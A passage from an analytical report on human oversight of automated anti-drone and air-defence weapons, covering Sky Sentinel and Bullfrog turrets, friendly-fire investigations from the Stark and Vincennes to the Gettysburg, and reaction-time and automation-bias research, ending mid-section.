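Russia publicises the turrets' failures. *Украинскую зенитную турель по цене танка Т-64 сожгли дешевым дроном* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Российская газета, claims that a fibre-optic drone worth about $1,000 flew up to a Sky Sentinel on a tower near Kharkiv and destroyed it. The experts it quotes conclude that the turret's electronic "eyes" and "brain" have serious problems. They cannot know this from a video of one hit, because the turret may have been switched off or out of ammunition. But the cost argument for turrets is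 weaker if a defender has to keep replacing them. A $150,000 turret has to stop at least five $35,000 drones before it costs less than the drones it destroys, although the building it saves may be worth far more than either.

The U.S. Army paper *Sky Sentinel*, published in April 2026, acknowledges the system's short range and trouble with bad weather, but still recommends that the Army adopt similar cheap, automated air defences.

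### Bullfrog and the Army's moving gun

In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, an American turret from Allen Control Systems, for a two-vehicle anti-drone system that has so far relied heavily on jamming. Bullfrog finds and tracks a drone and aims an ordinary M240 machine gun at it. Military Times reports that the Army and Navy already use the turret. It also cites the company's figures for maximum effective range, nearly half a mile (about 800 metres), and cost per kill, "as low as $10".

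At very roughly a dollar a round, $10 buys ten rounds, or about one second of fire. That may well be enough to destroy a drone in good conditions, but "as low as" describes the best case, and the figure evidently leaves out the price of the turret. A buyer would want to know how many rounds the gun fires per drone destroyed, including those fired at drones that get away. Military Times does not report that number, the value of the contract, or who approves each shot. American policy requires human judgement over the use of force, but not necessarily a separate approval for every target.

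TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that a gun marketed against drones can also follow people on the ground. This is unsurprising, since software that keeps a gun aimed at a moving drone can do the same with a running person. It does not show that the Marines plan to use Bullfrog against people. But, as with the Phalanx and missiles, a good record against drones would not show that the gun is safe to use against people.

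The U.S. Army is adding similar aiming software to a remote weapon station already on many of its vehicles. In April 2026, a team tested it at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland by shooting at drones from a moving vehicle. This is harder than shooting from a fixed tower because the software has to correct for the vehicle's movement as well as predict the drone's. The team adapted the software from a cancelled helicopter programme and fed it readings from the vehicle's sensors.

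The U.S. Department of War's *Army Armaments Center Develops New Counter-UAS Capability* (2026) quotes the project officer, Nick Cascia, as saying that the work was paying off "once we started destroying drones", but it gives no hit rate or speeds. The team plans to make both the vehicle and the drones faster in later tests, so the April trial was probably an easy one. The announcement also includes a photograph of a soldier in Texas using this type of weapon station to watch for people crossing the border. Nothing suggests that his station had the new software, but the Army designed the software to be shared widely.

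### Who decides to fire

Published accounts disagree on whether Sky Sentinel needs a person's permission to fire. Kabachynskyi wrote in 2025 that it detects, tracks, calculates the shot and fires, "All on its own." ITC.ua's *Hunter of «Shahed»* first says it works without human intervention, then says it requires human authorisation. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* paraphrases Ihnat as saying that the turrets can open fire without an operator's direct intervention. But Babel also gives the machine guns' calibre as 50 mm, about four times the real figure, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

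Reporters who visited the company say a person approves firing. In the BBC report that Інше ТВ reposted, the turret finds the drone, works out its path and aims, and the operator confirms with one press of a button. Charter 97 (2026), relaying the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, likewise calls the turrets semi-autonomous. According to UA.News and Главком's *У Києві почала працювати лазерна установка для знищення шахедів* (2026), both summarising the BBC's visit, opening fire also requires agreement from Ukraine's Air Command and a duty officer.

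All of these visits were to one company, which has good reason to reassure people who live near its guns. Still, accounts from reporters who saw the control room are better evidence than a publicity article about a prototype. Sky Sentinel may well be able to fire by itself, with Kyiv's operators still required to approve each target. If so, it would count as an autonomous weapon system under the American definition, which depends on what a weapon can do.

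It is unclear whether Air Command approves fire on each drone or clears an area of sky for a period. Clearing an area would be more practical with 14 seconds or less to act. Air Command's approval helps either way, because it should know where Ukrainian aircraft are. F-16s are still the main defence against jet drones, and Báo Mới reports that a shortage of missiles makes pilots fly close enough to use their cannon, which exposes them to fire from their own side's guns. A turret operator looking at a grey shape on a screen may have no other way to know that a friendly fighter is behind it.

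The operators are not necessarily soldiers. The BBC's *From AI to interceptors, Ukraine is trying to drone-proof its skies* describes mothers, taxi drivers and veterans who had trained for a few weeks to run guns in the Kharkiv region. A company spokesman compared the work to playing on an Xbox. A few weeks may be enough to learn to recognise a Shahed and press a button, but it seems less likely to prepare someone to overrule the machine when the picture is unclear and a drone is seconds from a power station.

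The gun can also endanger people on the ground, which the operator's picture of the drone does not show. When an air raid alarm interrupted the BBC's visit, the reporters had only a couple of seconds to run for cover before the gun could start firing. A Carmine Sky representative warned them that a bullet does not choose its target. C-RAM's rounds destroy themselves if they miss, but Sky Sentinel fires about 13 conventional bullets a second, and those that miss fall to the ground. The operator is tens of kilometres away and watching the drone, so the people below depend on the air raid warning and on where the company put the turret.

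### One person and several drones

A single button press can be a real decision if the operator has time to look and a reason to refuse. Suppose an operator can approve fire on jet drones only once they are within two kilometres, and the gun needs the last 4 seconds to fire. The operator then has about 10 seconds to decide. If five drones arrive together at five turrets under one operator, each gets 2 seconds of attention. If fog cuts the approval distance to 500 metres, the operator has no time to assess even one drone.

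Russian industry is planning for even more guns per operator. Sputnik's *Russia Rolls Out New AI-Powered Anti-Drone Weapon* (2026), a state outlet's report from an arms exhibition, describes a turret that finds targets, ignores decoys and judges how dangerous each object is. One operator can run 4 to 16 turrets. With 16 jet drones in the example above, the operator would have about 0.65 seconds for each. The turret can track targets only up to 80 metres a second, well below the speed of a jet drone. Slower drones would give the operator more time, but the operator would still have to divide their attention among all the guns.

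Approving earlier would give the operator much more time. If radar picks up the 16 drones at 10 kilometres, the operator has about 68 seconds before the guns must fire, or just over 4 seconds for each drone. However, the operator would then be approving a radar track instead of a picture. That may be acceptable over Kyiv. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so most of what flies towards the city during a raid is hostile. If half of the objects are hostile and the computer labels 99 per cent of both kinds correctly, a "hostile" label is right 99 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent in the earlier example where only one aircraft in 1,000 was hostile. The computer is most likely to mislabel Ukraine's own interceptor drones, since they are small, fast and near the same targets.

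An army that installs the same turret beside a working airport in peacetime could not count on those odds. The guns on offer there may have even less range. UA.News' *Denmark tests turret with eight shotguns against drones* describes an Italian system that tracks up to five objects and leaves the decision to fire to its operator. Its shotguns reach about 100 metres at most, and a small drone flying at 30 metres a second covers that distance in just over 3 seconds. The operator therefore has to decide before the drone is in range or approve whatever the screen shows.

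The makers argue that the machine does what people are bad at and leaves them the decision that matters. Critics reply that the operator decides less as the machine does more of the work leading up to that decision. *Meaning-less Human Control*, the study of older air defences mentioned earlier, argues that operators need to understand how the system picks targets, know the situation around it and have a real chance to question its choice. An operator who sees only the targets that the software presents, already marked and with the gun already aimed, may have none of these, even without automation bias. Requiring approval also lets the operator refuse a wrong target, but it doesn't help when the software fails to show a drone.

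Critics are right about what could happen, but they have no more data on these turrets than the public does. Neither Ukraine nor the manufacturers have published how often operators refuse a target, how long they take to decide, or how often their refusals turn out to be correct. Those figures would help to settle the matter. If operators almost never refuse, the software may be excellent, or they may be pressing the button out of habit. Testing them with targets they ought to reject would show which is true.

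### From aiming aid to automatic fire

In theory, a gun can go from manual control to firing without human approval in a few steps. First a person aims with a joystick. Then the computer aims and the person fires. Next the computer also finds the targets, and the person only confirms them. After that, removing the confirmation may take little more than changing a setting.

The Turkish company ASELSAN shot down a jet-powered drone with its GÖKDENİZ naval gun in a live-fire trial, after an operator authorised the firing with one button. HeadTopics' *Semi-autonomous ship defense system downs jet drone in live-fire trial* reports that the gun also has a mode in which it carries out the whole engagement by itself, including against several targets. The Phalanx has offered a choice between these two modes for decades, but offering such a gun in a container for commercial vessels, as ASELSAN also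 does, is new. Crews on those vessels would not normally have a navy's training or know as much as a navy does about who else is nearby.

Sky Sentinel has not moved steadily toward less human control. In 2025 it was publicized as a gun that fired on its own, but in 2026 reporters found people pressing buttons. In between, the weapon went from being a front-line prototype to defending a city where friendly fighter jets fly overhead, which is a good reason for more caution. In October 2026, UNITED24 Media again wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system". This could mean that a person must approve firing or can veto it, or the wording may just be loose.

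Faster drones are nevertheless creating pressure towards automatic fire. Jet drones made up nearly 60 per cent of those Russia launched in the last full week of November, and Báo Mới reports that they give crews seconds to react, compared with minutes for propeller drones. If operators start to miss drones because they press the button too late, commanders will want the guns to fire without a button press, at least on bad nights. People outside the control room would struggle to notice the change, because a gun that waits half a second for a habitual press looks much like one that does not wait.

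## Accident investigations: firing too late and firing at the wrong target

Armed forces say little about their weapons' mistakes unless an accident is serious enough to bring an official inquiry. Two of the best-documented accidents happened in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the American frigate USS *Stark* did not fire at two missiles that hit it, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired at an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Neither accident fits the argument for or against automatic weapons very well, though supporters can cite the first and opponents the second.

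### USS *Stark*: the gun that did not fire

Iraq and Iran were at war and attacking ships in the Gulf. More than an hour before an Iraqi Mirage jet attacked the *Stark*, an American radar aircraft warned the ship that the jet was approaching, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The crew knew about the jet but did not realise in time that it had fired.

The Los Angeles Times (1987) published the official timeline. The crew detected the jet's radar and judged that it was searching rather than guiding a missile. At 10:09 p.m., with the jet about 12 nautical miles away, they radioed a warning, and 37 seconds later they sent a second. At about the same time, they detected that the jet's radar had locked on, and a lookout saw what he took for an incoming missile. At 10:10, they locked the ship's own fire-control radar on the jet. About five seconds later, a missile hit the port side.

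The missiles took almost two minutes to reach the ship, so the pilot had probably fired at least one before the crew sent the first warning.

The Stark's Phalanx gun never fired. According to published accounts, it was in standby mode, in which it does not engage anything by itself. The ship also did not turn to a position from which the gun could fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*, so switching to automatic mode might not have been enough. Unnamed technicians claimed that the gun had been waiting for a computer part, but an official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* had no evidence for this, and the ship had reported no such problem that day.

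Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the USS Stark could have defended itself without being hit first if the crew had used its combat system properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that his team blamed failures of command and accused the captain of "laxness". The captain and the weapons officer left the Navy without being court-martialed. The U.S. Naval Institute considers Sharp's inquiry more authoritative than the congressional one because his team questioned everyone involved, while the congressional investigators interviewed only enlisted sailors.

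The attack on the *Stark* is fair evidence that people can fail to act even with an hour's notice of an aircraft and two minutes' notice of its missiles. But people had also chosen the gun's setting, and a crew that does not expect an attack has little reason to switch the gun on.

### USS *Vincennes*: correct data and a wrong report

After the attack on the *Stark*, American commanders in the Gulf received clearer rules. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. In practice, a captain could fire when he was less certain of an attack.

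On 3 July 1988 the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The flight's route to Dubai led towards the ship. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what Aegis had measured. The table compares these measurements with what the crew believed and did.

| Time after detection | What Aegis measured | What the crew believed and did |
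|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 47 nautical miles away, at 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 2 to 3 min | 40 miles away, sending a civilian code | Began radio warnings. One operator saw a military code and announced an F-14 fighter |
| 4 min | 28 miles away | The captain proposed to fire at 20 miles, and his superiors agreed if he gave a warning first |
| 5 min | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire |
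| 6 to 7 min | 15 to 10 miles away, still climbing | An operator reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 7 min 5 s | 9 to 10 miles away, above 13,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |

The decision to fire was therefore the captain's and not the computer's, and two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later.

Singer's explanation, that nobody would overrule the computer, fits the tapes poorly. The crew trusted the computer too little on altitude, which is close to the opposite of automation bias. The computer had the altitude right throughout, and the display in front of the operator who reported a descent would have shown a steady climb. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the report on his own console but passed it on. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything" and that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The inquiry offers "scenario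 fulfillment" as a possible explanation, meaning that a person who is sure what is happening misreads facts that do not fit.

The equipment still contributed. Warships use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends coded radio signals to aircraft and receives automatic coded replies. The operator of the console that displayed the military code had to set by hand the distance from which it received replies. He had set it to the airport, and as the airliner flew away he may have picked up a military aircraft still on the ground. Someone then entered "F-14" into the system, and the label stayed there although the military code never reappeared. The large screens that the captain relied on could not display altitude in real time.

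Regional orders made matters worse by requiring crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". General George Crist, who headed Central Command, had this guidance corrected afterwards. He also noted that the captain had moved his best air-defence officer to the adviser's post and left a less experienced officer in that officer's old job. The ship therefore lost someone who might have checked the reports.

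Crist and Crowe disagreed about the altitude error. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was silent, heading for the ship and closing at five to six miles a minute during a gunfight. Crowe's reading deserves some caution, since he had first told the public that the airliner was diving, flying faster than 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows that Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims. Crowe's argument is still plausible, because a captain who waited for complete certainty might have waited until an attacker was within range.

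At 20 miles the captain had permission to fire and his adviser wanted him to, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals that would confirm an attack. A weapon set to fire automatically at any silent, approaching aircraft at that distance would have killed the passengers a minute or two sooner. But software that warned the captain that the aircraft was climbing might have saved them. Crowe suggested adding the word "ascending" or "descending" to the large screens. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators.

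### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews operating Patriot, the US Army's main air defence missile system, shot down two allied jets and killed three airmen after Patriot's computer misidentified the aircraft. Patriot waits for human approval before firing in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how multiple safeguards failed together.

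The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a descending jet because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that set off no warning in the cockpit. A simpler, unencrypted code could have identified the jet, but the battery had not loaded those codes, perhaps partly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, its crew also had to rely on a neighbouring battery for a wider view of the airspace.

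The crew had about one minute, which on the earlier assumptions is plenty of time for human approval. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, without teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

American and British officials described the causes differently. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and reports no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but also listed the rules, the training and the computer's criteria among the causes. The American statement was only a short press release, but anyone who read nothing else would blame the aircraft.

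Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18 near Karbala. Two accounts describe what people decided. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's summary. According to the summary, a battery misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile, and a command centre marked it as one. Seconds later, another battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two launches.

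John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, gives another version in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Commanders had responded to the Tornado accident, he writes, by putting the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired, but they left the computers in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a missile and found White's jet.

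Hawley's account is more credible because his team had read documents from the official inquiries. He published it many years later, though, and in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) he had written more simply that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. The public record does not show whether a person ordered the launch or triggered it by accident.

Either way, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because one source of interference could have misled both radars, just as one firework can set off both a camera and a microphone.

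### How rare the mistakes were, and what to change

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, identified three main problems. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software.

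The board did not consider Patriot a failure. Its crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and eight of those engagements were clear successes. Crews would need automatic procedures against a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft.

Because of that ratio, silence on IFF was poor evidence that an object was hostile. If IFF had failed on one sortie in 1,000, for example, about 41 friendly aircraft would have flown without answering, compared with nine enemy missiles. Crews who knew only that an object had not answered would have been wrong to call it hostile about four times out of five. Speed and flight path normally separate jets from missiles, but the criteria that the Tornado met were too broad to do this reliably.

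The accidents look much rarer when counted per flight than per Patriot engagement. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of them against friendly aircraft, which is 18 per cent. The per-flight figure is closer to the risk a pilot took on each sortie, although many flights may never have come near a battery. Neither figure measures how often the computer mislabelled an aircraft, because some wrong labels may not have led to a launch.

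Hawley traces the problem to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is little else to mistake for a target. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where aircraft also fly. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the operators' training did not cover this.

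There had also been warnings in combat during the 1991 Gulf War, when signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars confused Patriot, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Early in that war the computers directed the batteries' response and soldiers had no part in the decision to fire, but units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley argues that Patriot's apparent success nevertheless made the Army complacent, and that it then reduced training and put less experienced people in the crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

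The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley's team had recommended much the same, but he is less hopeful that it works. He considers reliable human supervision of a complex automatic system an "unreasonable performance expectation", because people lose concentration when nothing happens for hours. A general described the job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one, whatever the rules require. He would train operators for longer and on harder cases. In 2017 he reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

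Hawley does not want people to approve every shot. He accepts that they could not keep up with a large missile attack and that operators can also trust a machine too little. The Army learned the danger of overcorrecting after White's death, when the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Requests for permission would often have taken too long against ballistic missiles, but fortunately no more of them arrived.

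People also made mistakes when no Patriot computer had given them wrong information. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy missile site.

### Accidents with automatic guns

An automatic gun's short range does not protect friendly ships close by. In February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that produces false radar echoes. By the usual account, the Phalanx gun on the nearby frigate USS *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the *Missouri* but did no serious harm. The gun operated as set, but nobody had allowed for a friendly ship behind the decoy.

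In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American A-6 with its Phalanx gun during an exercise. The aircraft was towing a practice target, and the gun tracked the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to accounts of the investigation, an officer was to blame for ordering the gun to fire while the aircraft was still in range.

The deadliest case is also the hardest to interpret. In October 2007 a computer-controlled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired on South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, killing nine. Early reports suggested a software fault, and people still cite the accident as an example of a robot turning on its owners. The official explanation was reportedly that a mechanical part broke and let the gun swing round. If so, the accident shows the importance of maintenance and of keeping soldiers out of the line of fire, but it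 is very weak evidence about automatic target selection. Counting it as a misidentification would be a mistake without stronger evidence.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

On 22 December 2024, USS *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The pilot of one jet saw the missile rise into the night sky as he descended towards the carrier. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports no deaths or major injuries.

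The strike group had entered the Red Sea only a week earlier. Hours before the accident, it had launched its first attack on the Houthis, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had good reason to expect more missiles while friendly jets were flying towards the ships.

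A new shift had also taken over in the ship's combat centre as the jets were coming back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. The fault was in the ship rather than in the aircraft, as it had been with the Tornado, but in both cases a crew could take a missing reply as a sign of danger. Operators who know the equipment is faulty can discount a missing reply and call the carrier, but the new shift on the *Gettysburg* had no reason to do so.

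The Navy published its inquiry in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) summarises the findings as a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. By the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to give "Bittersweet", the code word for possible friendly fire. Janes also lists a lack of integrated training among the causes. According to these findings, the crew misidentified the jets, partly because of faulty equipment, and the ship did not fire by itself.

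The Navy called the accident preventable. Few of the causes were new, since the *Vincennes* crew had also faced real attacks, an ambiguous aircraft and misleading IFF information. The displays had changed since 1988, but even with better displays, operators won't know about a fault that the previous shift failed to mention.

### Machine, people and the way they fit together

The table compares the cases. The South African entries stay open because the cause is disputed.

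| Case | Weapon and mode | Time available | Error | What people did | Part played by automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stark*, 1987 | Phalanx on standby | Almost 2 minutes of missile flight | No defensive fire | Left the gun on standby and did not turn the ship | None, because it was not in use |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Aegis, human approval | About 4 minutes after the captain's first warning | Airliner taken for a fighter | Misreported its altitude and authorised the shot | Small: misleading IFF reading and poor displays |
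| *Missouri*, 1991 | *Jarrett*'s Phalanx, automatic | Seconds | Fired at chaff near a friendly ship | Left the gun in automatic mode | Direct |
| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | Phalanx, fired on an order | Controlled by the exercise | Aircraft tracked instead of its target | Gave the order too early | Partial: the gun tracked the wrong object |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot, crew launched | About 1 minute | Jet taken for a missile | Accepted the computer's label | Large: the computer misclassified the jet |
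| F/A-18, 2003 | Patriot, automatic according to Hawley | Very short, as for a ballistic missile | Jet or false track taken for a missile | Ordered a launch, or only readiness | Large, and direct in Hawley's account |
| South Africa, 2007 | 35 mm gun, mode disputed | Seconds | Gun fired on its own side | Disputed | Disputed |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024 | Aegis missiles, crew fired | Minutes | Friendly jets taken for a threat | Misidentified the jets | Partial: faulty IFF |

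Some of these causes are plainly machine faults, in which equipment such as the Tornado's transponder and the *Gettysburg*'s IFF stopped working as its makers intended. Others are human faults, as on the *Stark*, whose officers had a working combat system, a warning and enough time. Another competent crew would probably have done better.

The Patriot accidents are harder to assign to either group. The computer applied the criteria its programmers had given it, and the crews did what their trainers had taught them. A different crew with the same training would quite likely have fired too. The fault was in combining a computer that depended on people to catch its mistakes with crews the Army had trained not to look for them. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18, the procedure was even worse, because the same order prepared the launchers and let them fire. The officer who gave it either did not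 know this or forgot.

The *Vincennes* belongs partly in this category. Poor displays and a bad default label made the mistake easier, but the adviser could have caught it by looking at the console in front of him. How much to blame him depends on how far back an investigator traces the causes. Hawley traces the Patriot accidents to design and training decisions made years before, which is useful for preventing the next one. But if we always went back that far, no operator would ever be responsible, and that seems too generous to a trained officer who ignored correct data.

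Lack of time also explains only part of these failures. On the *Stark*, on the *Vincennes* and in the Tornado case, people had between one and four minutes, much longer than the last few seconds in which automatic guns are most useful. They used those minutes badly because they expected the wrong thing or had nobody to ask, and a faster weapon would not have corrected either problem.

### What accident reports leave out

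Investigators study accidents, so their reports contain almost no cases in which the same weapons and crews performed correctly. On 2 July 1988, the day before the *Vincennes* fired, USS *Halsey* warned away an Iranian F-14 that looked threatening. Crowe's review covers that encounter in one sentence because nobody died.

A count of accidents can easily mislead because it leaves out the mistakes that people caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that weapons needing human approval misidentify 1,000 harmless aircraft and people catch 950 of the mistakes. Fully automatic weapons, which armies use far less, misidentify 20, and nobody catches any. The accident files would contain 50 cases with human approval and 20 without. Approval would look like the greater danger, although it had prevented 95 per cent of the possible shootdowns. The files could also look the same if the weapons needing approval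 had made far fewer mistakes and people had caught almost none of them.

The eight cases therefore show how these weapons can fail, but not how often they fail or whether human approval reduces the number of deaths. To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many harmless aircraft each weapon tracked, how many it labelled as threats and how many of those labels a person rejected. The 41,000 sorties in 2003 give only a rough idea of the first number. Hawley's evidence of mistakes that crews caught is limited to anecdotes about close calls in 1991.

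## Experiments on people who supervise fast machines

Experiments can fill some of the gaps in accident files, because researchers know which alarms or recommendations are wrong and can count how many of them people reject. But researchers can't safely run such tests with loaded weapons and real airliners, so most of the evidence comes from students, drivers and survey respondents doing simpler tasks.

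### Seeing, understanding and judging

People are fastest when they only have to press a button as soon as something appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand, who pressed a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye pattern appeared on a screen. Participants took 0.23 seconds on average, or 0.21 after the researchers subtracted the delay in the monitor and mouse. Detecting the pattern took an estimated 0.13 seconds of that. Participants expected a new pattern every second or two and had nothing to decide, yet about 3 per cent of their presses came too early or too late to be genuine responses.

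People take longer to respond when they have to choose between actions. In *Age-related changes in motor planning for prior intentions*, people pressed the left or right arrow key to match an arrow on the screen. Young adults took 0.37 seconds on average and older adults took 0.41, although the half-second limit for answering may have kept these averages low.

Taking in a whole scene takes even longer. In *Aging and Visual Counting*, adults aged 21 to 60 needed less than half a second to say how many dots they saw when there were three or fewer, but about 2 seconds when there were eight. A supervisor facing eight drones might need that long just to count them. In the more complex virtual scenes of *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search*, young adults took 0.84 to 0.97 seconds to select the right object after their eyes had landed on it.

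None of these tasks involves deciding whether an object is a legitimate target. That decision depends on other information, such as a flight plan or a radio reply, which takes time to find. A reaction time of a fifth of a second is therefore not evidence that a person can supervise a gun that fires half a second after detecting something.

### Waiting for something to go wrong

Supervisors may also have to wait for hours before they need to react. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to watch for faint, rare echoes from submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they noticed. They missed more of the double jumps as the two-hour session went on, and most of the decline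 in their performance came within the first half hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely avoided this decline.

The decline is relevant to weapons, but the task is different. An automatic gun can sound an alarm, so its supervisor has to notice one false alarm after hundreds of correct ones, rather than spot a faint echo.

A more reliable machine can make its errors harder for a supervisor to catch. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Greater reliability can still reduce the number of wrong shots. Suppose a gun selects 10 wrong targets in every 1,000, and its supervisor stops three of them. If an improved gun selects only two and the supervisor stops neither, wrong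 shots fall from seven to two. But the manufacturer can no longer count the supervisor as a safeguard against those two.

### Taking over a car

The largest body of evidence on how quickly people can intervene comes from cars that drive themselves until they need help. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the delay between a warning or a dangerous event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering.

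The average was 2.7 seconds overall and 2.25 seconds in urgent situations. Averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, but the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The table shows differences between conditions within the same studies.

| Condition | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Second take-over instead of the first | 1.0 s faster |
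| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning alone | 1.4 s faster |
| Driver could anticipate the request | 0.5 s faster |
| Driver holding a device such as a phone | 1.3 s slower |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | 1.2 s slower |
| More time available | 1.4 s slower |

The results for warnings, anticipation and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. The last row may not indicate worse performance, because drivers with more time often use it to check their mirrors before acting.

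The 3 seconds that the time-budget calculations allow for a veto is therefore a reasonable average, but it is too short to use as a deadline. Suppose supervisors also average 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds and the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. About a third of them would then need more than 3 seconds, and one in 20 would need 5 or more. Real figures could be worse because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the averages exclude drivers who never reacted.

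Touching the brake is easier than dealing with the danger. One review judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully. In some studies, drivers under pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Surprise and distraction probably delay weapon operators by a second or more, as they do drivers, and a sound probably works better than a light. The averages from the driving experiments carry over less well. Weapon operators may be more alert than somebody reading in a driving seat, but they have a harder problem. All but 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions that included a request to take over, which an operator would not get from a weapon that had mistaken an airliner for a missile.

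### Following wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias come closer to this problem, because people have to reject advice that looks sound. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested a decision aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight when a new target appears. Sixty-four university students trained for about an hour and a half and then used a printed table to choose which missile to redirect. In one of their two trials, the table also ranked the candidate missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because it did not account for intelligence they had received separately.

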